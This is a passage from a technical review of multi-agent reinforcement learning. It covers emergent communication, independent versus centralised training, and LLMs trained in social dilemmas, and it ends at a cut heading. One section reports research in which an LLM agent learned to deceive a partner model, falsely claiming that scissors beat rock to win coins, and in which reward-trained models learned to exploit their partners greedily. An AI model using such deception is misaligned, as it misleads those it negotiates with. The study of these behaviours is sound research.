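Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the conflict between two agents to see when the agents still communicate. The sender sees a target direction on a circle and sends one symbol. The receiver, which sees no target, then chooses a direction. The sender's loss is the angle in degrees between this direction and its own target, and the receiver's loss is the angle to a different target $b$ degrees away from the sender's. If the receiver guesses at random, both have an average loss of 90.

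The agents learned separately, and the sender learned only from its rewards. The researchers tested values of $b$ from 0 to 180 in steps of 30. Communication clearly reduced the errors when the conflict was small, became negligible at 120, and did not occur at 180, where one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss. The agents' policies usually never settled, but their performance held up. For each value of $b$, the researchers searched over 100 combinations of settings and reported the best, so the results show that selfish agents can learn to communicate but are weaker evidence of how often they will.

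Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that communication is proportional to cooperation, because the lowest combined error rose in proportion to $b$. Part of that rise is geometric, since the two errors add up to at least $b$ wherever the receiver points, even if it knows both targets exactly.

The failure at 120 is easier to interpret because a receiver that understands the code can aim straight for its own target, leaving the sender with an error of $b$. That error is smaller than the sender would expect from random guessing if $b$ is 60, but larger if $b$ is 120. When $b$ is 120, pointing halfway between the targets would give both agents an error of only 60, but the sender's message cannot force the receiver to aim there.

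### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

Earlier evidence on selfish agents was discouraging. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao and colleagues, 2018), two agents negotiated over how to split a set of goods. They could communicate through proposals, which had a built-in meaning in the game, and through messages whose symbols had no preset meaning.

Selfish agents, each rewarded for its own share, used proposals to negotiate fairly but made no effective use of the messages. Prosocial agents, which shared a reward, learned to use them. This fits the three conditions. A prosocial agent has good reason to reveal which goods it wants, and its partner has good reason to believe it and act accordingly. A selfish agent that reveals what it wants most may only help its partner demand more in exchange for those goods. An honest sender can also still act greedily afterwards, as some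 language models trained for their own payoff do.

Lazaridou and Baroni describe similar failures of cheap talk in games like Gathering, which have many steps and reward each agent separately. One remedy was to reward agents for influencing what others do. Noukhovitch and colleagues caution that influence is a poor measure of communication between competitors, because a successful lie also influences the listener.

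They also dispute Cao and colleagues' explanation. They think the selfish negotiators did learn to communicate, but badly, because communicating well did not benefit both of them. After a slight change to the game, selfish agents communicated successfully. A shared reward is therefore one way to make messages worthwhile, but agents with separate rewards can also communicate successfully if both stand to gain.

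### Learning when to stay silent

An agent with separate interests may want to speak at some times and keep quiet at others. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, built a method called IC3Net that lets it choose. Each agent $j$ has a gate $g_j$, which is 1 if it speaks and 0 if it stays silent. Agent $i$ then receives

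$$c_i = \frac{1}{J-1}\, C \sum_{j \neq i} g_j h_j$$

where $J$ is the number of agents, $h_j$ is agent $j$'s hidden state and $C$ is a learned matrix. If every gate is open, this is essentially CommNet's average. The agents learn from rewards when to open their gates, and unlike CommNet's agents, each learns from its own reward.

Singh and colleagues tested the gates with predators searching for a prey that could not move. A predator lost 0.05 per step until it reached the prey, and what it earned after that depended on the setting:

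- In the cooperative setting, each predator at the prey earned 0.05 times the number of predators there. A second arrival raised the first one's reward from 0.05 to 0.10 per step, and the predators talked almost all the time.
- In the mixed setting, each earned 0.05 regardless of the others, and the predators talked some of the time.
- In the competitive setting, the predators at the prey divided 0.05 among themselves. A second arrival cut the first one's reward to 0.025. The predators rarely talked, and when they did, it was before they reached the prey.

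The prey could also send messages and earned 0.05 per step until a predator found it. The prey learned to stay silent in all three settings.

The agents adjusted their communication to what they gained from it, but the competition was milder than it sounds. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that the opponents shared network parameters and that the competitive task begins with a cooperative stage, in which everyone benefits from a faster search. Sharing parameters also makes it easier for a predator to benefit from talking. When one predator learns to talk while searching, the same update makes the others more talkative, so the first predator gets information in return. Predators that learned separately would have no assurance of this.

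Singh and colleagues also compared IC3Net and CommNet with silent agents on the same tasks. The table gives average steps for the mixed hunting task, where fewer is better, and success rates for the other tasks.

| Task | Silent, own rewards | Silent, averaged reward | CommNet: always talks, averaged reward | IC3Net: own rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting, 3 predators, 5-by-5 grid | 16.5 steps | 16.4 steps | 9.1 steps | 8.9 steps |
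| Hunting, 5 predators, 10-by-10 grid | 28.1 steps | 28.0 steps | 13.1 steps | 13.0 steps |
| Hunting, 10 predators, 20-by-20 grid | 75.0 steps | 77.4 steps | 76.5 steps | 52.4 steps |
| Cars at a junction, medium difficulty | 3% | 3% | 54% | 89% |
| StarCraft search, smaller map | 35% | 18% | 9% | 64% |
| StarCraft search, larger map | 9% | 1% | 2% | 17% |
| StarCraft combat | 75% | 52% | 88% | 87% |

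Communication made the largest difference at the road junction, where cars could observe only their own positions and had little chance of avoiding a crash without communicating. Singh and colleagues fixed IC3Net's gate open in this task, so the gate does not explain its lead over CommNet. They credit the separate rewards, which gave each car a clearer signal about its own driving.

On the smaller StarCraft search map, where ten units had to find one enemy, CommNet's agents communicated constantly and succeeded half as often as silent agents trained on the same averaged reward. Singh and colleagues saw them gather at one point and then explore together, although they would have covered more ground by splitting up. In combat, staying together concentrated their fire, and CommNet did as well as IC3Net. IC3Net's search results varied widely between runs. On the larger map, the spread was almost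 as large as the average success rate, so its lead over silent agents there is uncertain.

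## Independent against centralised training on hunting and combat tasks

Centralised training helps agents while they learn, whereas messages help them while they act. Most forms of it leave each agent to act alone after training. The evidence that it prevents avoidance is mixed, and independent learners did better in some hunting and combat tasks. Centralised training could prevent avoidance because a method that uses information about every agent's actions can distinguish a bad action from a good one that a partner failed to support.

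### Three ways to train agents together

In the fullest form of centralised training, a central controller chooses joint actions for the whole team. The number of joint actions it has to learn about grows exponentially with the size of the team.

A second form gives each agent its own policy and trains it with the help of a central critic. A critic estimates the future reward $V$ to expect from a situation. After each step, the agent compares what happened with that estimate:

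$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

If $A$ is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat its action. The critic in independent PPO (IPPO) receives only the agent's own observation, while the critic in MAPPO receives the whole state. Suppose a hunter fails to catch its prey because its partner was far away and out of sight. If the critic's input includes the partner's position, it predicts a low return, so the failure makes $A$ only slightly negative. Without that information, the critic predicts a higher return, so $A$ is more negative and the hunter learns to try less often.

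This help is limited because $V(s)$ does not include the partner's next action as an input. The climbing game has only one state, so MAPPO's critic receives no information there that IPPO's lacks, and both methods average over the partner's choices. The same is true of any task in which every agent already observes the full state. Some other central critics, such as the one in the MADDPG method, also take the agents' actions as inputs.

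The third form builds the team's value from values for each agent's own actions, as VDN and QMIX do:

$$\text{VDN: } Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_i Q_i \qquad\qquad \text{QMIX: } \frac{\partial Q_{\text{team}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \text{ for every agent } i$$

Training compares $Q_{\text{team}}$ with the rewards the team receives and uses the error to adjust every agent's network at once. The condition on $Q_{\text{team}}$ can keep QMIX from representing the right values, as in the hunt with penalised captures.

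### Independent PPO in StarCraft

In 2020, most new methods for cooperative tasks used centralised training, and researchers often tested them on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. In this set of simulated battles, each agent controls one unit, and the team fights units controlled by the game's built-in program. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) showed in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that IPPO could match or beat the leading centralised methods in these battles.

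On a hard map called "corridor", IPPO won 80% of battles, while MAPPO had won none in another group's results. IPPO won 60% to MAPPO's 9% on a map with six units against eight, and 90% to 80% on one with eight against nine. IPPO also beat QMIX on all three. To check whether the critic caused the gap with MAPPO, Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors gave their own agents a critic that saw the full state, and performance fell substantially on several hard maps. The full state contains more information, but it is also larger and includes details that don't matter to a given agent, which can slow learning, as extra observations did for Tan's hunters.

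Earlier independent methods had done much worse in StarCraft, and the difference seems to lie in how PPO limits changes to a policy. PPO compares the new probability of an action with the old one through the ratio $\rho = \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)$, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio within the given limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an agent that chose an action half the time gains nothing further from a good result once it has raised the probability to 60%. It has to collect new experience before it goes further. Without clipping, the agents did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping protects independent learners from some of the effects of non-stationarity,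 for example by suppressing disastrous updates.

IPPO also suffered from relative overgeneralisation on a hunt with a penalty of 2 for lone attempts. The researchers think StarCraft is easier because a battle lasts many steps, so agents can turn one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of simpler ones. For example, a unit that sees its partner advance can still follow a moment later. These agents also shared network parameters, so the result shows only that they didn't need a central critic. They may still have needed some joint training.

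### Four games in 2021

In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Subramanian and Crowley (2021) used four games other than StarCraft, all from PettingZoo, a software library of multi-agent environments. They trained each method five times with its default settings.

Two of the games were cooperative. In Space Invaders, independent deep Q-learning beat QMIX and two other centralised methods, although MAPPO did best. In the other cooperative game, each of two agents was given its partner's target but not its own, and had to communicate it. Independent Q-learners matched the centralised methods there only when their networks had memory. In Pong, which is competitive, independent Q-learning came second to a method that models its opponent, and well ahead of MAPPO and MADDPG.

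The fourth game mixed cooperation and competition: three predators chased a faster prey, and all three received the same reward when any of them touched it. Independent agents did well individually, and the prey trained by Q-learning became very good at dodging, but the predators did not learn to work together to trap it. MADDPG's predators did only slightly better, despite a central critic. MAPPO's predators scored much higher, and their rewards rose and fell as predators and prey took turns adapting to each other.

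Lee and colleagues conclude that MAPPO's predators had learned to cooperate and the independent ones had not, but the difference in scores may have other causes. Each method trained both predators and prey, so MAPPO's predators may have scored more because they faced easier prey. The game was also fully observable, so a critic with access to the whole state should have had no real advantage over an independent one. The researchers took independent PPO and MAPPO from different software libraries, and some of the gap may come from differences in the code.

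### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

More recent results favour central critics somewhat more often. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared IPPO and MAPPO using a separate network for each agent, settings tuned for each scenario and ten training runs. The median difference favoured MAPPO in 29 of 32 scenarios, though some differences were tiny. MAPPO was ahead on 11 of 12 maps modelled on the StarCraft challenge, including two of the three hard maps on which IPPO had won in 2020. The 2020 agents shared a network and ran in a different simulator, so the reversal doesn't show that either study was wrong.

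*TABX* (2026), which introduces another battle simulator, reports some opposite results. IPPO beat MAPPO in three combat scenarios, while QMIX beat independent Q-learning in several.

The ranking of the methods also changes from task to task within a single study. In *SACHI*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) trained five standard methods on the same tasks with a common set-up. Higher scores are better, but scores cannot be compared across tasks.

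| Task | Independent Q-learning | IPPO | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent knows only its partner's target | −36.1 | −34.7 | −34.6 | −38.4 | −28.8 |
| One agent directs another that can't see the target | −27.7 | −20.4 | −19.4 | −25.7 | −18.5 |
| Two agents share a message that a third must not decode | 42.4 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 47.7 | −14.3 |
| A team hides its target from an opponent | 33.5 | 23.5 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
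| Each agent must occupy a different zone | −2.4 | −2.8 | −2.5 | −2.6 | −2.6 |

Independent Q-learning came first of the five methods on the last two tasks, and QMIX came last on two tasks. Methods that combine information from all the agents before each one chooses did far better than any of the five on the last two tasks. Gupta and colleagues' own method scored 85.0 and −0.4. Its agents need one another's information when they act, because the method calculates each agent's values from everyone's observations, although Gupta and colleagues describe the agents as acting without communication.

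*Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?* (de Kock, Pretorius and Shock, 2025) compared IPPO with a central PPO controller that chose the joint action. The controller found the best outcome in the climbing game, and IPPO did not. With enough training for the controller, the same was true in larger versions of the game, which had up to seven agents with eight actions each, or about 2.1 million joint actions. The controller also kept up with IPPO on small foraging tasks, but in simulated warehouses and StarCraft-style battles it learned slowly and needed much more memory.

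Results also depend on which tasks researchers choose. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, argue that StarCraft is a poor test of full cooperation because it rewards skill against opponents whose behaviour is fixed. They found that many methods that did best on StarCraft could fall behind standard ones on tasks such as pushing a box that takes two agents to move. All 11 methods they compared use centralised training, so the results don't show how independent learners would have performed.

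### Teams with the same score

These comparisons mostly use a team's score, which doesn't show how the agents achieved it. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) uses a test in which agents choose tasks at different locations. If several choose the same task, the closest agent gets it and the others lose a turn. Of 276 comparisons between two methods, 121 had average scores within 1% of each other. In 38 of those 121, agents trained with one method lost turns at least twice as often as agents trained with the other. Some of these gaps may be small in absolute terms, since both rates could be low.

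The hidden differences did not consistently favour either kind of training. In a foraging task with two agents, independent Q-learning and MAPPO both scored almost perfectly, but the independent learners made 65% fewer failed attempts to collect food. In the task-choosing test, when the researchers retrained three methods with a penalty for choosing the same task, independent Q-learners still did so almost twice as often as QMIX's agents. The penalty changed each method's score by less than 0.4%, so the score would hardly have shown its effect.

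A low conflict rate can also be misleading. In a warehouse with four robots, those trained with MAPPO blocked each other far less often than those trained with IPPO, largely because they got little done. They made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.7 for those trained with IPPO.

Another approach is to measure how much one agent's action reveals about another's. Mutual information does this in bits. If two agents each go left half the time and always choose opposite directions, seeing one agent's move settles the other's, which is worth 1 bit. If they choose independently, the measure is 0. To exclude dependence that arises because both agents react to what they see, Tessera and colleagues calculate it for given observations:

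$$I(A_i; A_j \mid O_i, O_j)$$

They found this kind of coupling in 24 of 37 scenarios, and signs that one agent's past behaviour affected another's later actions in 30. But they counted any value above the average after shuffling the agents' actions. A scenario passed if any agent's value exceeded that average in any of up to four training set-ups, so some scenarios could pass by chance. Agents with a memory did significantly better than agents without one in only 16 of the 37, so many of the scenarios hardly test whether agents can coordinate when they have to work out what they cannot see.

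### Two predators and two prey

In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif and colleagues (2026) measured both performance and coordination. Two predators chased two prey on a grid, and either predator could capture a prey alone by entering its cell. A captured prey stayed in play, and an episode ended after two captures or 200 steps. Each capture added 100 to the predator's reward and subtracted 100 from the prey's, and every step subtracted 5 from each predator's reward.

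The experiments used a 5-by-5 grid and an 8-by-8 grid, with three speed settings (equal speeds, faster predators or faster prey) and either limited or unlimited stamina. Training lasted 200,000 episodes in every case, and each main condition was repeated with ten random seeds. The agents stored their values in tables, which removes the uncertainties of neural networks.

Under independent Q-learning, or IQL, each agent kept a table for its own five actions and learned from its own reward. Under central Q-learning, or CQL, each team kept one table for its 25 joint actions and learned from the sum of its members' rewards. To choose an action, a CQL agent averaged the joint values over everything its partner might do:

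$$a_i = \arg\max_{a} \; \frac{1}{5} \sum_{b} Q(s, a, b)$$

Predators and prey could each be trained either independently or centrally, which gives four pairings and avoids the problem with the 2021 hunt. Suppose central training makes predators take 6 steps longer to catch prey, and makes prey get caught 10 steps sooner. If both sides use it, captures come about 4 steps sooner, so the centrally trained predators look better even though central training has harmed both sides.

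CQL did worse in both roles on both grids. Its predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to catch their prey, and its prey were caught up to 24.4 steps sooner. The differences were statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and all 24 on the larger one. When both sides used the same method, however, the apparent winner on the small grid depended on relative speed. CQL episodes lasted longer at equal speed, because CQL hurt the predators more than the prey, and tended to be shorter with faster predators, because it hurt the prey more than the predators.

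### Arriving together without hunting together

To find out whether the predators helped each other, Atif and colleagues switched learning off and replayed the trained agents. Their main test was whether a pair beats its parts. Let $c(1,2)$ be the number of captures per step when the two trained predators hunt together, and let $R$ stand for a predator that moves at random. The pair's gain is

$$\big[c(1,2) - c(R,R)\big] - \big[c(1,R) - c(R,R)\big] - \big[c(R,2) - c(R,R)\big]$$

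Suppose two random predators together make 0.02 captures per step, and a trained predator paired with a random one makes 0.05. Each trained predator adds 0.03, so two trained predators that don't affect each other should make 0.08 together. If they make 0.10, they gain 0.02 from hunting together. If they make 0.07, they get in each other's way or waste effort on the same prey.

A pair could pass this test for reasons other than teamwork, so the researchers counted a team as coordinated only if its predators also caught prey together or flanked it more often than random predators facing the same prey. Each difference had to appear in at least eight of ten seeds, be statistically significant and reach a minimum size. The table covers 24 combinations of pairing, speed and stamina on each grid.

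| Measure | What it counts | 5-by-5 grid | 8-by-8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching together | Captures with both predators within one step of the prey | Above random in 20 | Never above random |
| Flanking | How often two predators close to the same prey are on opposite sides of it | Below random in 21 | Never above random |
| Pair beats its parts | Extra captures from hunting as a pair | Above zero in 2 | Never above zero |

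On the small grid, the predators often arrived together, but usually from the same side, and they seldom gained from it. Two predators that each chased the nearest prey would behave like this. A predator that held back to cut off an escape route might help the pair but miss the capture. The wolves in Wolfpack face a similar choice.

In both cases where the predators did better as a pair than separately, they were independent learners (IQL) and the prey used CQL. The gains were barely statistically significant, and they disappeared when the agents always took their best moves instead of acting at random 10% of the time. CQL predators never met the full definition of coordination, and they caught prey together less often than IQL predators in all 12 comparisons on the small grid.

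The researchers recorded their predictions before measuring coordination on that grid, and most were wrong or only partly right. They had expected predators to work together more when the prey were faster or stamina was limited. Instead, joint catches were least common with faster prey, and limited stamina reduced them in 11 of 12 comparisons, so making solo hunting harder was not enough by itself to get the predators to hunt as a pair.

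### Why the central table didn't help

Centralised training made episodes longer partly because the agents shared a reward, which makes it harder for an agent to tell what its own actions achieved. On the small grid at equal speed, when both sides used the same method, training independent learners on the team's reward made episodes 3.3 steps longer, and the joint table added another 4.3.

The joint table contains more values to learn. With 23 free cells, the small grid has $23^4$, or about 280,000, possible arrangements of the four agents. The larger grid has 58 free cells and about 11.3 million arrangements. For each arrangement, an IQL agent has 5 values to learn and a CQL team has 25. On the small grid, the IQL predators tried 67–83% of their actions, while the CQL predators tried 18–27% of their joint actions. On the larger grid, the IQL predators tried 34–43% and the CQL predators 7–9%.

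CQL's agents, like Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners in the climbing game, also lost much of what they had learned when they averaged over the partner's actions. Averaging could make circling behind a prey look worse than a direct chase, even if the partner would always make the right move.

Atif and colleagues therefore tested predators that used the same kind of table but always chose the best joint action unless they were exploring. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, this cut capture time from 40.8 to 23.7 steps. The pair clearly outperformed its individual members and flanked more often, but it caught prey together no more often than random predators, so it did not meet the full definition of cooperation. In the other small-grid settings, the change made little difference or slowed the predators down.

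On the larger grid, the same change never helped and made the predators 6–15% slower, probably because they had rarely tried the joint actions they were choosing. All values started at 0, and most rewards for predators were negative. Once a predator tried an action, its value usually fell below 0, so untried actions looked best. In 80–94% of visits on the larger grid, the team had never tried the joint action it rated highest, compared with 14–27% on the small grid.

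### How a tie-breaking rule chose the winner

Untried actions also tie in value. In the usual code, IQL takes the first tied action on the list, here a move to the right, while CQL chooses one at random. Atif and colleagues compared the two methods first with this difference and then with random tie-breaking for both. The table shows how many more steps CQL episodes lasted than IQL episodes on the larger grid when both sides used the same method.

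| Setting | Usual code | Same tie-breaking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | +5.5 | −5.6 |
| Equal speed, limited stamina | +6.4 | −10.9 |
| Faster predators | +8.4 | +0.4 |
| Faster predators, limited stamina | +6.2 | −5.8 |
| Faster prey | +0.2 | −6.2 |
| Faster prey, limited stamina | +13.4 | −4.6 |

With the usual code, IQL captured prey sooner than CQL in five settings. When both methods used the same rule, CQL was faster in five settings, and the faster method changed in four. All but the two smallest differences were statistically significant, so running more seeds would not have exposed the problem. On the small grid, where the agents had tried most of the actions they rated best, changing the rule altered capture times by at most 2 steps.

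A study that relied on mutual information alone could also mistake the effect of this rule for cooperation. Predators that always took the first tied action tended to move in the same direction, so one predator's move better predicted the other's. This dependence was higher than with random tie-breaking in all 12 comparisons, yet none of these predators coordinated.

The researchers propose three checks for such comparisons:

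1. Play trained agents and random agents against the same random opponents, to confirm that the trained ones have learned something.
2. Measure how much of the environment the agents have explored, and how often they choose actions they have never tried.
3. Use the same tie-breaking rule for every method, and report it.

The agents on the larger grid passed the first check in every setting, but the second showed that most of their moves were still choices among untried actions. The third check matters mainly for tables, because neural networks rarely produce exact ties. However, a network can also be wrong about joint actions it has seldom seen.

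### What the hunt leaves open

The size of CQL's disadvantage depended partly on the extra rewards agents received for moving closer to their prey or farther from their predators. Without these rewards, the gap between the methods at equal speed shrank to at most 1.4 steps when both sides used the same method. Extending training to a million episodes roughly doubled the gap on the small grid, although that test used only three seeds. The researchers did not tune the learning rate or discount factor for either method.

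The trained predators were also specialised to the prey they had trained with. On the small grid with unlimited stamina, new prey that trained against fixed IQL predators lasted 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the original prey. A team's capture time therefore depends partly on the opponents it trained with, even when a study compares the methods role by role.

The task never requires teamwork, so hunting alone is worse only if a pair could do better, and the lack of coordination is not necessarily avoidance. The drop from 40.8 to 23.7 steps suggests that coordination could help in at least one setting, and that ordinary CQL predators missed this gain. In the other settings, two predators hunting separately may have done nearly as well as any team could. Atif and colleagues built a version in which each capture needs two predators, where a central table would help more, but they did not run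 it.

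## Language models trained for their own payoff

Almost all the agents described so far, including the predators on the grid, began training with no useful habits. Language models start with many cooperative habits from human text and later training. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), six models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without reasoning before they answered. Five cooperated in at least 93% of rounds, however much of the game's history they saw. The sixth, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round but only 25% when it saw 80.

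*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) tests whether such habits survive when each model learns to improve only its own payoff.

### Three games for two models

All three games last ten rounds.

- The first is the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers called the actions A and B and never named the game, so that the models could not simply recall advice about it.
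- In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 apiece to an agent, and both agents can see all the values. They propose at the same moment how many of each item to keep.
- In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Both send a message and then propose how many coins to keep. They see each other's hands and proposals before the next round.

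If the two proposals $p_1$ and $p_2$ add up to more than ten coins, the game scales them down, so that agent 1 receives

$$\frac{10\,p_1}{\max(10,\; p_1 + p_2)}$$

Two agents that both ask for all ten coins get five each. Five coins are worth 50 to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If the agent with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets all ten coins, worth 100, and the average rises to 50. Both agents can expect to hold the winning hand equally often, so both gain from this arrangement over time.

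The training method, a version of GRPO, runs several games from the same random starting conditions. It compares an agent's return in each game with its average return in the others, and makes the choices that led to above-average returns more likely. The two players were copies of one model and shared its parameters, so they were not strictly independent learners. But the method evaluated each copy's choices only by that copy's own payoff.

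### How the models became greedy

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models this way, and every model became greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. The two bargaining games are weaker evidence that training destroys cooperative habits. The Qwen models improved for a while before they collapsed, but the Llama and Gemma models did poorly from the start and went straight to greedy play.

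In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to ask for as much as possible of everything, including items worth more to their partner. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin.

The agents had nothing to gain by lying, because their partners asked for every coin whatever they were told. When Piche and colleagues used the same method to train an agent against a fixed partner that did respond to messages, the agent learned to deceive it. The partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to reason only briefly. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and should get them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The agent began to profit after about 50 training steps.

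The researchers also trained agents on the sum of both players' payoffs. Two such agents earned 49.9 each per round, compared with 27.5 each for two greedy ones. But when one of these cooperative agents played a greedy agent, it earned 17.5 and the greedy agent earned 50.6. An agent that asked for all ten coins whenever it held the winning hand would average at least 25, so the cooperative agent must sometimes have asked for fewer when it held the winning hand.

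Under these payoffs, greed benefits an agent mainly by protecting it from the other agent's greed. It raises the agent's payoff by 10 against a greedy partner, from 17.5 to 27.5, but by only 0.7 against a cooperative one, from 49.9 to 50.6. By the self-interest measure used for Commons Harvest, cooperation would become the better choice against either kind of partner if each agent kept no more than about 70% of its own reward.

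### Exploiting a partner without being able to leave

An agent that takes every coin from a generous partner exploits that partner instead of avoiding it. Exploitation and avoidance are both self-centred, but the three games allow only exploitation of the two, because an agent cannot leave and everything it earns depends on what its partner does.

Suppose either agent could leave and earn 30 per round alone. Two greedy agents would both leave, since they earn only 27.5 together, and two cooperative agents would stay. A cooperative agent with a greedy partner would also leave, and the greedy one would then earn about 20 less per round. The option to leave could therefore replace exploitation with avoidance. It could also teach agents to be less greedy, because a greedy agent would risk losing its partner.

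### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Summed rewards made agents cooperative but easy to exploit. Opponent shaping tries to avoid this by making cooperation depend on what the partner does. The first such method was LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. To the ordinary update of a learner's parameters, $\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1$, LOLA adds a second term:

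$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 \;+\; \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

Here $\delta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The factor $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ shows which changes in the partner's policy would benefit the learner. The factor $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ shows how the learner's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns. Their product favours policies that teach the partner to benefit the learner. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that an agent gains by switching from ordinary learning to LOLA.

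LOLA assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong when both agents use LOLA, because each then expects to shape the other without adapting itself. LOLA also requires too much computation for language models, because the amount grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is about $5 \times 10^{19}$ for a model with 7 billion parameters.

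*LOQA* (2024) assumes that the partner prefers actions with higher value to itself, and works out how the learner can change those values without modelling the partner's parameter updates. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reduces this idea to a change in how much credit an agent's choices receive, and proves that LOLA and LOQA implicitly do something similar.

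### The update, term by term

In Advantage Alignment, agent 1's choice in round $t$ receives the credit

$$C_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

Positive credit makes the choice more likely in future, and negative credit makes it less likely.

- $A^1_t$ is agent 1's advantage, which measures how much better than expected things went for it from that round on. An ordinary learner uses only this term.
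- $A^2_t$ is the same quantity for the partner. It is positive if the round turned out well for the partner.
- The sum records how well agent 1 did in earlier rounds. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more weight.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. At $\beta = 0$, the method is ordinary learning.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and that in the second round a generous choice has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, while a greedy choice has +1 and −2. If the partner treated the agent well in the first round, so that the agent's advantage was +2, the sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the generous choice receives a credit of −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 2.24. If the partner treated the agent badly, so that its advantage was −2, the sum is −1.8 and the generous choice receives a credit of −4.24.

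| | Credit for a generous choice | Credit for a greedy choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −1 | +1 |
| After good treatment | +2.24 | −2.24 |
| After bad treatment | −4.24 | +4.24 |

An ordinary learner becomes greedier whether its partner treats it well or badly. With the added term, the agent learns to respond to good treatment with generosity and to bad treatment with greed, much like tit-for-tat. A partner that is also trying to raise its own return then benefits from treating the agent well.

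The sum measures how well the agent has done but not why, so an agent that did well by exploiting its partner gets the same push towards generosity as one whose partner was kind. Piche and colleagues found that if $\beta$ is set too high, agents can increase the added term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

Duque and colleagues prove that the added term has no effect once the agents are at a Nash equilibrium. This keeps good equilibria stable, but constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term has to steer agents away from it before they settle there.

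### What reciprocity earned

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment. Half of its training games were against earlier versions of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with partners that always cooperated. Against constant defectors, they lost the first round and then defected.

In Trust-and-Split, two of these agents earned 41.6 each. When paired with a greedy partner, the new agent earned 26.2 and the partner 30.0, while an agent trained on summed rewards earned only 17.5 with a greedy partner. The new agents were not purely fair, since they earned 44.9 with a partner trained on summed rewards and left it with 37.1. Results were similar in Split No-Comm, where two of the new agents earned 109.8 each, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for two greedy agents.

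A greedy agent therefore earns 30.0 from a partner trained with Advantage Alignment, less than two such partners earn from each other. To test whether a selfish learner would discover this, the researchers trained a new agent for its own payoff against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, and it learned to cooperate. The same training method had made every model greedy in self-play, but this time the partner already rewarded cooperation.

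Removing parts of the method one at a time showed what each contributed. The figures are average payoffs over three training runs.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer of earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games that start alike | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term ($\beta = 0$) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

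Only the added term mattered in all three games. The buffer prevented a collapse in Split No-Comm but made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split. Comparing games with the same starting conditions mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free-form messages make payoffs vary widely.

The method was not reliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight main training runs turned greedy. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 combines two different outcomes. Piche and colleagues trace the bad runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to write its answers and those used in training, which eventually corrupted its language. With the same settings, all three runs of another model, Olmo3 7B, failed, and the model began to produce malformed text. They did not tune the settings for that model, so tuning might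 prevent the failure.

An alternative that needs no further training is to ask a model to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either bargaining game.

### What the partner has to reveal

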